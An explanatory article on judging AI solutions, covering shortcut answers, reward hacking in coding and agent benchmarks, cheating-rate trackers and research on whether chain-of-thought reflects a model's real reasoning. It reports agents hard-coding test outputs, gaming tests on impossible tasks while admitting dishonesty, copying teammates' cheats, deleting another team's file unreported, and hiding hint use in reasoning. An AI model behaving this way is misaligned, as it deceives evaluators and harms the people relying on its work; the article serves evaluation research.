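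So the rates are probably too low for hard problems, but nobody has shown that they are lower bounds for every model and difficulty level. The increase from easy to hard problems is more certain, since it remains under both calculations.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

In the main study, Ren and colleagues instructed the models to solve each problem step by step and did not mention shortcuts. They then tried four stricter instructions on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using medium and hard problems. All four instructions allowed the model to reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

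| Instruction | Accuracy | Solutions flagged | Adjusted accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve step by step | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Avoid a list of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 10.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove that no other answer is possible | 37.6% | 9.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Derive the answer, but use complete enumeration where the problem needs it | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
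| Name a method first, then label every key step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Ren and colleagues argue that forbidding shortcuts would have raised adjusted accuracy if the models had been able to derive the answers they reached by shortcuts. Adjusted accuracy stayed almost the same under the three milder instructions and fell under the strictest one, while the models abstained on many questions they had previously answered. The researchers conclude that much of the lost score had come from shortcuts and reflected little ability.

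The results with the milder instructions support this fairly well. When the instructions allowed complete enumeration for problems that needed it, flagged solutions fell by almost half, while accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. Models abstained on 13.1% of problems, so most of the abstentions must have replaced wrong answers. This is useful in itself, because a reader can act more safely on an admission of failure than on a wrong answer.

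The effect of the strictest instruction is harder to interpret. It lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 came from answers the panel would have flagged and 3.4 from answers it considered clean. In physics, where few correct answers had come from shortcuts, adjusted accuracy still fell from 26.7% to 20.9%, so some models were evidently giving up on problems they could solve.

Claude Opus 4.7's adjusted accuracy varied greatly with the wording of the instruction. It was 41.2% with the ordinary instruction, 44.3% with the list of forbidden shortcuts and 33.0% with the strictest instruction. The model's abilities were the same throughout, so the 11-point gap between the last two must reflect how cautious it was, how it presented its work, or how the panel interpreted that work.

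On some medium problems, models produced more solutions that were both clean and correct once shortcuts were forbidden. Adjusted accuracy in mathematics rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when models had to prove that no other answer was possible. In chemistry it rose from 52.4% to 64.3% under two of the instructions, though this result rests on only 42 solutions. A model that takes a shortcut may therefore be able to derive the answer when asked. An evaluator who wants derivations should ask for them and try more than one wording before concluding that a model cannot produce them.

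## Code and agent tasks in which the solution exploits the test

When a program checks the outcome, a model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The shortcuts in science problems affected only the model's own answer, but an *agent*, a model that takes actions on a computer over many steps, may also be able to edit the test or look up the solution.

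Whether such an act is inventive or dishonest can depend entirely on the rules. Suppose a programmer has to sort a list and calls the language's built-in sorting function. A colleague would hope for this at work, but it would be cheating in an exam on writing sorting algorithms.

### Two sorting functions

Suppose a model must write a function that sorts any list of numbers in ascending order, and the tests use the lists (3, 1, 2), (5, 5, 1) and (9, 8, 7, 6). One program stores the three sorted lists and returns the matching one when it gets a tested input. It returns any other list unchanged.

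Another program goes through the positions in the list from first to last. At each position, it compares the number there with every number in the list, again from first to last, and swaps the two whenever the number at the current position is smaller. With (3, 1, 2), nothing changes at the first position, because 3 is the largest number. At the second position, 1 is smaller than 3, so they swap, giving (1, 3, 2). At the third, 2 is smaller than 3, so they swap, giving (1, 2, 3).

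This rule sorts every list, although it looks like a mistake because it seems to send small numbers towards the end. The first pass brings the largest number to the front. Each later pass inserts one more number into the sorted part, which leaves the largest number at the current position, where nothing further along can displace it.

Both programs pass the three tests, but a few new inputs distinguish them. A list of four different numbers in random order has a 1 in 24 chance of already being sorted, so the program with stored outputs has a 1 in 576 chance of getting two such lists right.

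In a property-based test, the evaluator writes down what must be true of every output, and a computer generates the inputs. For a sorting program, the output must be in ascending order and must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Both conditions are necessary, because a program that always returns an empty list meets the first, and one that returns its input unchanged meets the second. Together the conditions allow only one output for each input, however the program finds it.

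The choice of inputs still matters. Suppose a program sorts correctly but drops repeated numbers. If it is tested on a thousand random lists of ten numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, there is only about a 4% chance that any list contains a repeat. If the numbers run from 1 to 10, almost every list contains one.

A person who reads the code will notice the stored lists immediately, and may spot a special case that random inputs would rarely trigger. But they might also reject the swapping program because its comparison looks backwards. If the program passes thousands of random tests, that is a good reason to recheck the comparison before calling it a bug.

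*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared methods for detecting exploits on programming problems where agents could easily store the expected outputs or edit the test files. A judge model was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and fresh tests improved detection only slightly. One likely reason is that an ordinary bug also fails a fresh test, while stored outputs are obvious in the code. Efroni considers both human readers and judge models potentially unreliable for less obvious cases, and so plants exploits in the tasks and automatically records when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted exploits but may miss others that an agent finds.

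### Why people admired some exploits

Earlier researchers called this behaviour specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had collected about 60 examples, described it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as "the flip side of AI ingenuity". In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down.

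Krakovna and colleagues explain why people could admire an agent that flips a block instead of stacking it. Someone who develops learning algorithms wants to know whether they can find a way to earn a given reward, and flipping the block is a new way. But it doesn't help someone who wants stacked blocks. The fault lies in the reward, and a better algorithm can make the problem worse by finding an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

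At the other extreme, they put Move 37, a surprising and pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. They place such solutions on a spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell desirable ones from undesirable ones.

In both the AlphaGo and Lego cases, the designers could have settled whether the solution was a success by saying whether they were content with the result. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, and the rules of Go define winning completely, so a strange move that wins is a success. The Lego researchers wanted something that their reward didn't fully describe, so a solution could earn the reward without doing what they wanted.

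Other cases are harder because nobody anticipated them. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked because of a simulator bug. An animator might keep the result, but an engineer who planned to build the robot could not.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A faulty check can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, was a standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and must change the code. It passes if its code satisfies hidden tests, some of which check the requested change while others check that existing functions still work.

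OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, even though three experts had vetted every problem when OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the description, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmers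 had fixed at the same time.

The audited problems were ones that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That figure amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A programmer who solved everything except those would score 83.6%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one Django problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning trace included a note that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. So passing a problem with unfair tests can be better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

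Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro until better tests were ready. OpenAI had also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### Asking whether a maintainer would merge the change

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, defines success more strictly in its FrontierCode benchmark. The model's code must be good enough that a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would merge it. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for the first version, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

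The grading combines tests, automatic checks and judge models. To address the `get_annotation` problem, a language model adapts the tests to the names and other details of the submitted code before they run. The tests the agent writes must fail on the original code, since a test that already passes there cannot show that the agent fixed anything. Another check limits how much of the project the agent may change.

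Each task's author also tries to break the grading, first by imitating a lazy or hostile programmer and looking for a wrong solution that passes, then by writing a valid solution unlike the reference and checking whether it fails. Other evaluators could copy this procedure with little effort. It would have exposed both the stored sorting outputs and a test that accepts only one function name.

Some criteria go beyond what the program does. In one task, a new function called `LOG_WARNING` had to handle every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the rest directly to standard error. The user would see the right text, but the solution failed because only the first line would go to a file if someone later redirected warnings there.

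Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the same bug exists in two places and the request mentions only one, a thorough agent fixes both. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, meaning it has a fault serious enough to stop a merge. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets.

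Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. A solution can clear every blocking criterion and still lose marks for style, so a model's score is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. The share that clears every blocking criterion must be at least as high as the score.

The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because reviewers found cases that the original changes had missed. One automated audit found a security flaw in a project's own code.

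Outsiders cannot easily check the grading, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Lu and colleagues say the first version's error rate was 81% lower, but they describe this figure in two different ways. In one place it is the reduction in wrong solutions accepted, compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another it is the reduction in all grading errors, compared with leading benchmarks generally. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels version 1.1 "Not enough info".

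### Counting how often agents cheat

A failed task and a dishonest pass both lower a quality score, so some evaluators count cheating separately. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of all.

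According to Faisal, Gray Swan's rate counts cases in which an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent would have passed a check on free space. A careless employee might do the same without meaning to deceive anyone, so the rate covers harmful carelessness as well as deliberate cheating.

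The estimates are also too imprecise to rank the leading models with confidence. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also had a rate of 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the leading models and those above 50% is far too large to be chance.

Government institutes define cheating more in terms of rules and access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or if the rules explicitly prohibit it. The American standards agency NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information that would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. Under that definition, reading the published fix counts as contamination, but reading a project's manual may be acceptable.

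| Evaluation | What it counts |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Success: the changed code passes all the hidden tests |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Success: the change meets every blocking criterion, with further marks for quality |
| Gray Swan | Cheating: tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary |
| UK AISI | Cheating: leaving the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule |
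| NIST | Solution contamination: using information that the real situation would not provide |

The same run can meet one of these definitions but not another, so rates from different evaluators are not comparable. Both institutes also warn that their detection tools can miss cases.

Instructions can also make it unclear whether exploiting a test counts as cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. Some may have treated that statement as permission. It is harder to make this excuse for the agents in *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, which reports experiments with a simple sorting task. When the task was impossible, agents often gamed the tests even though the instructions forbade it, and often acknowledged that they were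 being dishonest. Impossible tasks help identify cheating because no honest solution can pass. For example, no sorting function can satisfy both a test that expects (2, 1) to become (1, 2) and a test that expects it to stay the same.

Vaid also found that exploits spread between agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Runs in which agents share their work are therefore not independent, and measuring how often a model cheats by itself requires keeping the agents apart.

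### An order for the decisions

When a model passes a test in an unexpected way, an evaluator can ask four questions in this order:

1. Did the rules allow the action?
2. Does the result meet the user's purpose?
3. Does it work outside the test?
4. Can other people maintain it?

An evaluator should check whether the agent's actions were allowed before judging its code, because a forbidden action can produce excellent code. If an agent copies the published fix against the rules, the program may be useful, general and easy to maintain, but it is no evidence that the agent could have written it. If the rules were unclear, the evaluator should clarify them and run the task again before calling the agent dishonest.

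Purpose comes before generality because it determines how general a solution has to be. A table of the number of days in each month, with a rule for leap years, is a good program because the number of months is fixed, but a table of three sorted lists is useless to someone who needs to sort any list. The agent that deleted another team's file also failed to serve the purpose of its task, because people who ask for more space in a shared store still want the store to work for everyone.

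The table applies the questions to four sorting programs. The user wants a program that sorts any short list, and the rules allow any method except copying a published solution.

| Program | Allowed | Meets the purpose | Works outside the test | Maintainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unusual swapping method | Yes | Yes | Yes | With a comment explaining it |
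| Built-in sorting function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copied published solution | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |

A different purpose would change these verdicts. The swapping method sorts every list correctly, but it makes a million comparisons to sort 1,000 numbers, while a standard efficient method makes about 10,000. It would be a poor choice for a company with millions of records.

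## Checking whether the written reasoning produced the answer

When an agent submits a program, an evaluator can test the method itself by running the program on new inputs. A written derivation only describes a method, which may not be the one the model used. A grader who finds the derivation sound knows that the answer is justified, but not how the model got it.

### Faithfulness and validity

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It does not have to mention every calculation inside the network.

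Written reasoning is valid if its steps justify the answer, whether or not they produced it. Four pupils could each simplify 16/64 to 1/4 and differ in whether their written steps are valid and whether they used those steps to get the answer, with one pupil for each of the four combinations.

| What the pupil did | What the pupil wrote | Valid | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided both numbers by 16 | "I divided both numbers by 16" | Yes | Yes |
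| Struck out the 6s | "I divided both numbers by 16" | Yes | No |
| Struck out the 6s | "I struck out the 6s" | No | Yes |
| Noticed that 64 is four times 16 | "I struck out the 6s" | No | No |

Suppose a pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, but writes that they divided the top and bottom by 16. The written argument is faultless, but the pupil will still get 13/34 wrong. Another pupil finds the answer by noticing that 64 is four times 16, but writes about striking out the 6s. That argument deserves no marks, though the pupil will probably simplify the next fraction correctly.

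Barez and colleagues slightly blur the distinction between reasoning well and reporting that reasoning accurately. They list soundness among four properties that are jointly necessary for faithfulness, but also write that it is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report its reasoning accurately.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) uses "faithful" differently, to describe a step that is supported by the documents given to the model, whether or not it reflects the model's own process. Of the reasoning traces in its test set with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. That figure concerns the quality of the written steps, and the traces were chosen because judge models disagreed about them.

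### How a model added 36 and 59

Barez and colleagues discuss the best-known example of valid but unfaithful reasoning, which comes from research Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They traced which features inside the network had contributed to the answer.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel processes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other worked out only the last digit, using the remembered fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

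When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same estimate and digit pattern as before. According to the researchers, a model learns to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text and learns to add by a separate process, so its description need not match its method.

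A model can therefore describe a textbook method when it actually used a different one. But this model explained its method only after answering, so the case provides little evidence about reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used it.

The case also gives no reason to think that the model cannot add. Whenever the estimate is within 4 of the true sum, the last digit identifies the right answer. The researchers found the same digit feature active in quite different texts. In one, the model predicted the year of a journal's 36th volume by adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Schools don't teach this method, but it seems widely useful.

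### Asking for the answer alone

Few evaluators can trace features inside a network, so most tests of faithfulness change something and watch the answer. *CASE* (2026), which presents a training method, uses a simple picture with three parts: the question *Z*, the written reasoning *X* and the answer *Y*. In faithful reasoning the question affects the answer only through the reasoning,

$$Z \to X \to Y,$$

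while in unfaithful reasoning there may be a direct route from *Z* to *Y*.

The easiest way to check whether a model can reach an answer without written reasoning is to forbid it to write any. Mang and colleagues did this to study solutions that jump to the correct result without deriving it. They had their small model output only a final answer and checked whether the correct one was among its 64 most probable candidates. It was for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The rate was 83% for problems where the model's solution had contained an unexplained jump, compared with 63% for other false positives.

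Mang and colleagues think a significant part of the explanation is that the question and answer were in the training data, and the model memorised the answer but cannot reconstruct the derivation. They argue that the problems are too hard to solve at a glance and the answers too varied to guess. They also point out that the rates were similar on a benchmark whose answers include formulas and functions. But they acknowledge that the link with memorisation is only a correlation.

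The candidates they print suggest a different explanation for at least some answers. One problem concerns a triangle inside a circle of radius 13, and the answer is 468. Of the 13 candidates printed for it, 12 are multiples of 13. There are 76 positive multiples of 13 below 1,000, so 64 different random guesses among them would include the right one 84% of the time. Another problem asks how many numbers up to 2,024 have a certain property, and the answer is 809. The candidates include 1,012, 675, 1,350, 506 and 1,518, which are roughly a half, a third, two thirds, a quarter and three quarters of 2,024.

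These look like guesses built from the numbers in the question. So the probe shows that the model can often get the answer onto a fairly short list without writing any reasoning, but it is weak evidence that the model memorised the answer. Changing the radius to 11 would be a better test. A model that had memorised the answer might still put 468 near the top of its list, while one that was guessing would switch to multiples of 11.

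An evaluator can also misread either result of this test. A model that can answer without written reasoning may still have used it when it was available. If a model fails without written reasoning, it may need the extra computation more than the content. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which generating meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed.

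### Removing a hint

Another test plants a direct route and then takes it away:

1. Ask the question with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 468".
2. Ask the same question without the hint.
3. If the model is right only with the hint, look for any mention of it in the reasoning.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, reported by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a similar test, the Anthropic researchers looked inside a model as it worked on a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, including a value of 0.8 for a cosine, and arrived at 4. It had worked backwards from the hint to find what the cosine needed to be.

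A change in the answer does not always mean that the hint caused it, since a model that fails once may succeed on a second attempt. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking each question many times. They also disagree about what to conclude when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that treating an unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness assumes that a model's internal computation can be written out neatly as a list of steps. Reasoning could leave out the hint and still describe other factors that affected the answer. The rest of the argument may also be invented even when the model reports using the hint.

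The test's main limitation for studying an unusual correct solution is that it detects only the hints an evaluator knows about. The solution may come from a partly memorized paper in the training data, which is much harder to remove than a sentence in the prompt.

### Cutting and altering steps

Evaluators can also alter the written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions with at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The change might turn a 2 into a 7 or introduce a confidently stated wrong answer. If the model still reaches the right answer, the altered text did not determine it.

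The model Gemma-2-9B-IT followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K's school math problems, 22.3% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on these tests was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively, so it depended more on the written steps on the tests where it was less accurate.

The first comparison was unfair because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the school problems but words in the hard set. When they altered words in the school problems too, the model still followed only 6.5% of the errors, and it followed 64.5% when they altered numbers in the hard set's arithmetic tasks. The 40.9% may be too high, since human annotators judged that the model had ignored the altered step in 40% of one group of cases counted as following it. But the difference between easy and hard problems is large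 enough that it would remain even if many cases were mislabelled.

A model that ignores an altered step may be correcting an error, as a careful person would on finding a 7 where the question said 2. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* questions a related measure of how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. A model that can solve the problem without writing anything will look unfaithful on such a measure because it is good at the problem. And if someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12, a model can still reach 12 another way, even if it would normally have used that step.

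If a model follows an altered reasoning step, this shows that the text can influence the answer, but not that the original text described the model's internal computation. Jia and Mu make no claim about whether it did. Barez and colleagues add that edited reasoning may be so unlike anything the model would write that the model's reaction to it reveals little about its normal behaviour.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of reasoning steps without editing the text. They had a model continue 50 times from each point in its own reasoning and recorded the share of continuations that reached its original answer. A step counted as important if adding it changed this share. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, which did not change the share. When it later wrote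 that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the share rose from about 52% to 94%.

The two sentences look alike, and judge models were poor at telling such steps apart by reading them. Even models that Du and colleagues trained for the task reached only 10% to 20% of the achievable score on correct solutions. A grader who picks out the decisive moment in a trace by reading it may therefore be wrong. But resampling can also miss a necessary step. If the model would almost always work out a certain intermediate result, the step that contains it scores zero, even though the answer would be wrong without that result.

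### Tracking when the model commits to an answer

If a model takes its answer from a hint, it should be sure of the answer before it has written much reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, built a detector on this idea. After each step they inserted text that ends the reasoning and starts the answer, then looked at the probabilities *p*ᵢ that the model gave to each possible next token. Their measure of commitment is

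$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about −0.69 when it is split evenly between two. They combined these values over the whole trace, so early commitment gives a high score.

They tested the detector on three models with three to four billion parameters, in three situations. In the first, the question came with an answer attributed to a professor. In the second, they had trained the model on questions whose numbers matched their answers, so that it learned to copy the number. In the third, they had trained it with a faulty checker that also accepted any multiple of 5 for mathematics problems, or any answer containing a 2 for code problems. They counted a solution as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or fault in place and failed without it.

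The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compared with those of GPT-4o, which only read the traces.

| Source of the shortcut | Mathematics: GPT-4o | Mathematics: early commitment | Code: GPT-4o | Code: early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's answer | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.627 | 0.633 |
| Answer hidden in the question | 0.622 | 0.904 | 0.384 | 0.748 |
| Faulty checker | 0.602 | 0.906 | 0.522 | 0.796 |

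Asking the models how confident they were worked badly. In most cases they reported less confidence when taking a shortcut than when reasoning properly.

The comparison makes the detector look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold using labelled examples, and a current model might well be better at reading traces than GPT-4o, which is old. The faulty-checker results also matter less for judging correct solutions, because the shortcut answers there were wrong and an ordinary answer key would have caught them. The measure looks only at the first token of the answer, so a model can seem committed to an answer when only the first digit is settled. Zhang and colleagues found code harder than mathematics, which they attributed to its longer answers.

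A more basic problem is that a model can commit to an answer early without taking a shortcut. Someone who sees at once that 8,051 is 90² − 7² is sure of 83 × 97 before writing a line. Du and colleagues found that one small model, when allowed a long trace, was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step in 61% of its responses, with no hints planted. This means that much of the model's success came from problems it could solve reliably, where a capable solver would be expected to have an early answer. It doesn't mean that the model had already chosen its answer, because the measure lets it go on reasoning. An evaluator can use the detector to decide which solutions to examine, but not to distinguish a remembered answer from a quick insight.

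### How much traces are worth

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone has verified it by other means. A network computes many things in parallel, while a trace presents a single sequence of steps, so the trace is likely to leave out influences that mattered. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% built methods or safety arguments that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. An earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), estimated the share at 24.4%. The estimate for autonomous systems changed most, falling from 63% to 38%, but both figures are based on only a few dozen papers.

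The evaluation group METR reached a more hopeful conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers thought earlier hints had been too easy, because a model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down. They wrote harder hints, one of which gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin, so a model had to count the 54 characters and add them to get 4,056. They paired the hints with math problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

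METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. Showing the steps or mentioning the clue is a looser standard than full faithfulness. A model could meet it by writing that it saw "multiply 8 and 2" in a dream, as long as it also wrote out the calculation. The models did not reliably admit to using the clue. Even so, a judge model that saw the trace but not the clue detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that did not.

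METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, and this may have led the models to discuss the clues more openly than usual. METR's result still fits Jia and Mu's finding that written steps matter more on harder problems. Barez and colleagues accept much of this too. They want people to keep using traces for monitoring and suggest judging faithfulness task by task.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A trace is poor evidence of method when the model can answer the problem without it, and better evidence when the model cannot. An evaluator can check which case applies to a surprising solution by asking the model several times for the answer alone. But METR's judge only had to tell whether the model was working on a mathematics problem or deciphering a clue. It is harder to tell whether a model derived a formula or remembered it and then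 wrote a derivation, because both traces would consist of ordinary mathematics. METR did not test that distinction.

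## Testing whether an unusual path shows insight

To find out whether a model derived a formula or remembered it, an evaluator can set further problems on which the two explanations predict different results.

The model that factored 8,051 by writing it as 90² − 7² gave a sound argument that few people would use. It works because the factors, 83 and 97, are each 7 away from 90, and the product of two numbers is always the square of their midpoint minus the square of their distance from it. The model may have understood this, but it could also have written the same line without understanding it.

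### Rival explanations

| Explanation | How the model found 90² − 7² | What to expect on further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | It tried an arbitrary subtraction, which happened to work | Failure on most new numbers, and on most repeats of 8,051 |
| Search | It went through the squares above 8,051 until one left a square remainder | Success on new numbers, but with more work the further apart the factors are |
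| Recall | It had seen 8,051 in a textbook, where the number is a popular example | A quick answer for 8,051 and failure on less famous numbers |
| A pattern that happens to fit | It assumed that the next square up always leaves a square remainder | Success on 9,991, which is 100² − 3², but failure on 5,959, where only the third square works (80² − 21²) |
| A grasp of the structure | It knew that the factors lie equally far from their midpoint | Success on both numbers, and an ability to say which numbers suit the method |

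These explanations can overlap. A model might remember the general method instead of the answer, and it would then factor 9,991 and 5,959 easily. If it also knows why the method works and when to use it, it has insight, even though someone else invented the method. New problems can therefore test whether a model has grasped an idea, but not whether the idea was new.

Search is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it also works on new numbers. One sign of search is that a model tests 1,254 squares to factor 8,049 without detecting that the number is divisible by 3.

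### How much a passed test proves

Suppose that 20% of unusual correct solutions reflect insight. The evaluator sets a group of new variants, which models pass 80% of the time if they have the insight and 10% of the time if they don't. Out of 100 such solutions, 20 reflect insight, and 16 of those lead to a pass. Of the other 80, 8 lead to a pass. The probability of insight after a pass is therefore

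$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{16}{24} \approx 67\%.$$

After a failure it drops to 4 in 76, or about 5%.

The result depends heavily on how often models without insight pass. If the variants are so close to the original that half of these models pass, a pass raises the probability of insight only from 20% to 29%. An evaluator can learn more by finding variants that models without insight fail than by adding more variants of the same kind.

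Passing a second set of variants would raise the probability to 94% if the two results were independent, but a model that had memorised a general recipe would pass both sets. Asking the model a different kind of question, such as when the recipe fails, would be more useful.

How strongly a strange solution suggests insight depends on how often solutions with and without insight look strange. Suppose 50 of 1,000 correct solutions reflect insight, and 30% of these look strange, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 15 strange solutions reflect insight and 95 don't, so the probability of insight is 14% for a strange solution, up from 5% for correct solutions overall. If both kinds look strange equally often, the probability stays at 5%. If 10% of the insightful solutions and 20% of the others look strange, it falls to under 3%.

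Nobody has measured these rates for language models, but there is no reason to assume they favour insight. Bad reasoning can look very strange, as in the solution that reached 735 through a false claim about remainders and a multiplication error.

### The rules behind correct answers in ConceptARC

A study of visual puzzles gives a rough sense of how often a correct answer rests on the concept the puzzle was meant to test. The puzzles follow the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees a few coloured grids, each paired with a transformed version, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The study used ConceptARC, a simpler collection built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". It has ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task, for a total of 480 puzzles.

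In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the new grid and the rule, then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples.

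In one puzzle, the solver should output the colour in the middle of a row. The models received each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9, which the designers had assigned to colours arbitrarily. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often and take the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gives the right answer, but only because of which digits happen to stand for which colours.

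With text input and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people got right in an earlier experiment. But 20.9% of its correct grids came with unintended rules and 6.3% with incorrect ones, a total of about 27%. The total was similar for Gemini, about 19% for Claude, and about 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids, which were missing, unclear or beside the point. Excluding these cases raises the figure to about 9%. If people had used unintended or incorrect rules in all of them, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since 91% of the rules they could classify were intended, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. The earlier experiment also collected no rules for people's wrong grids.

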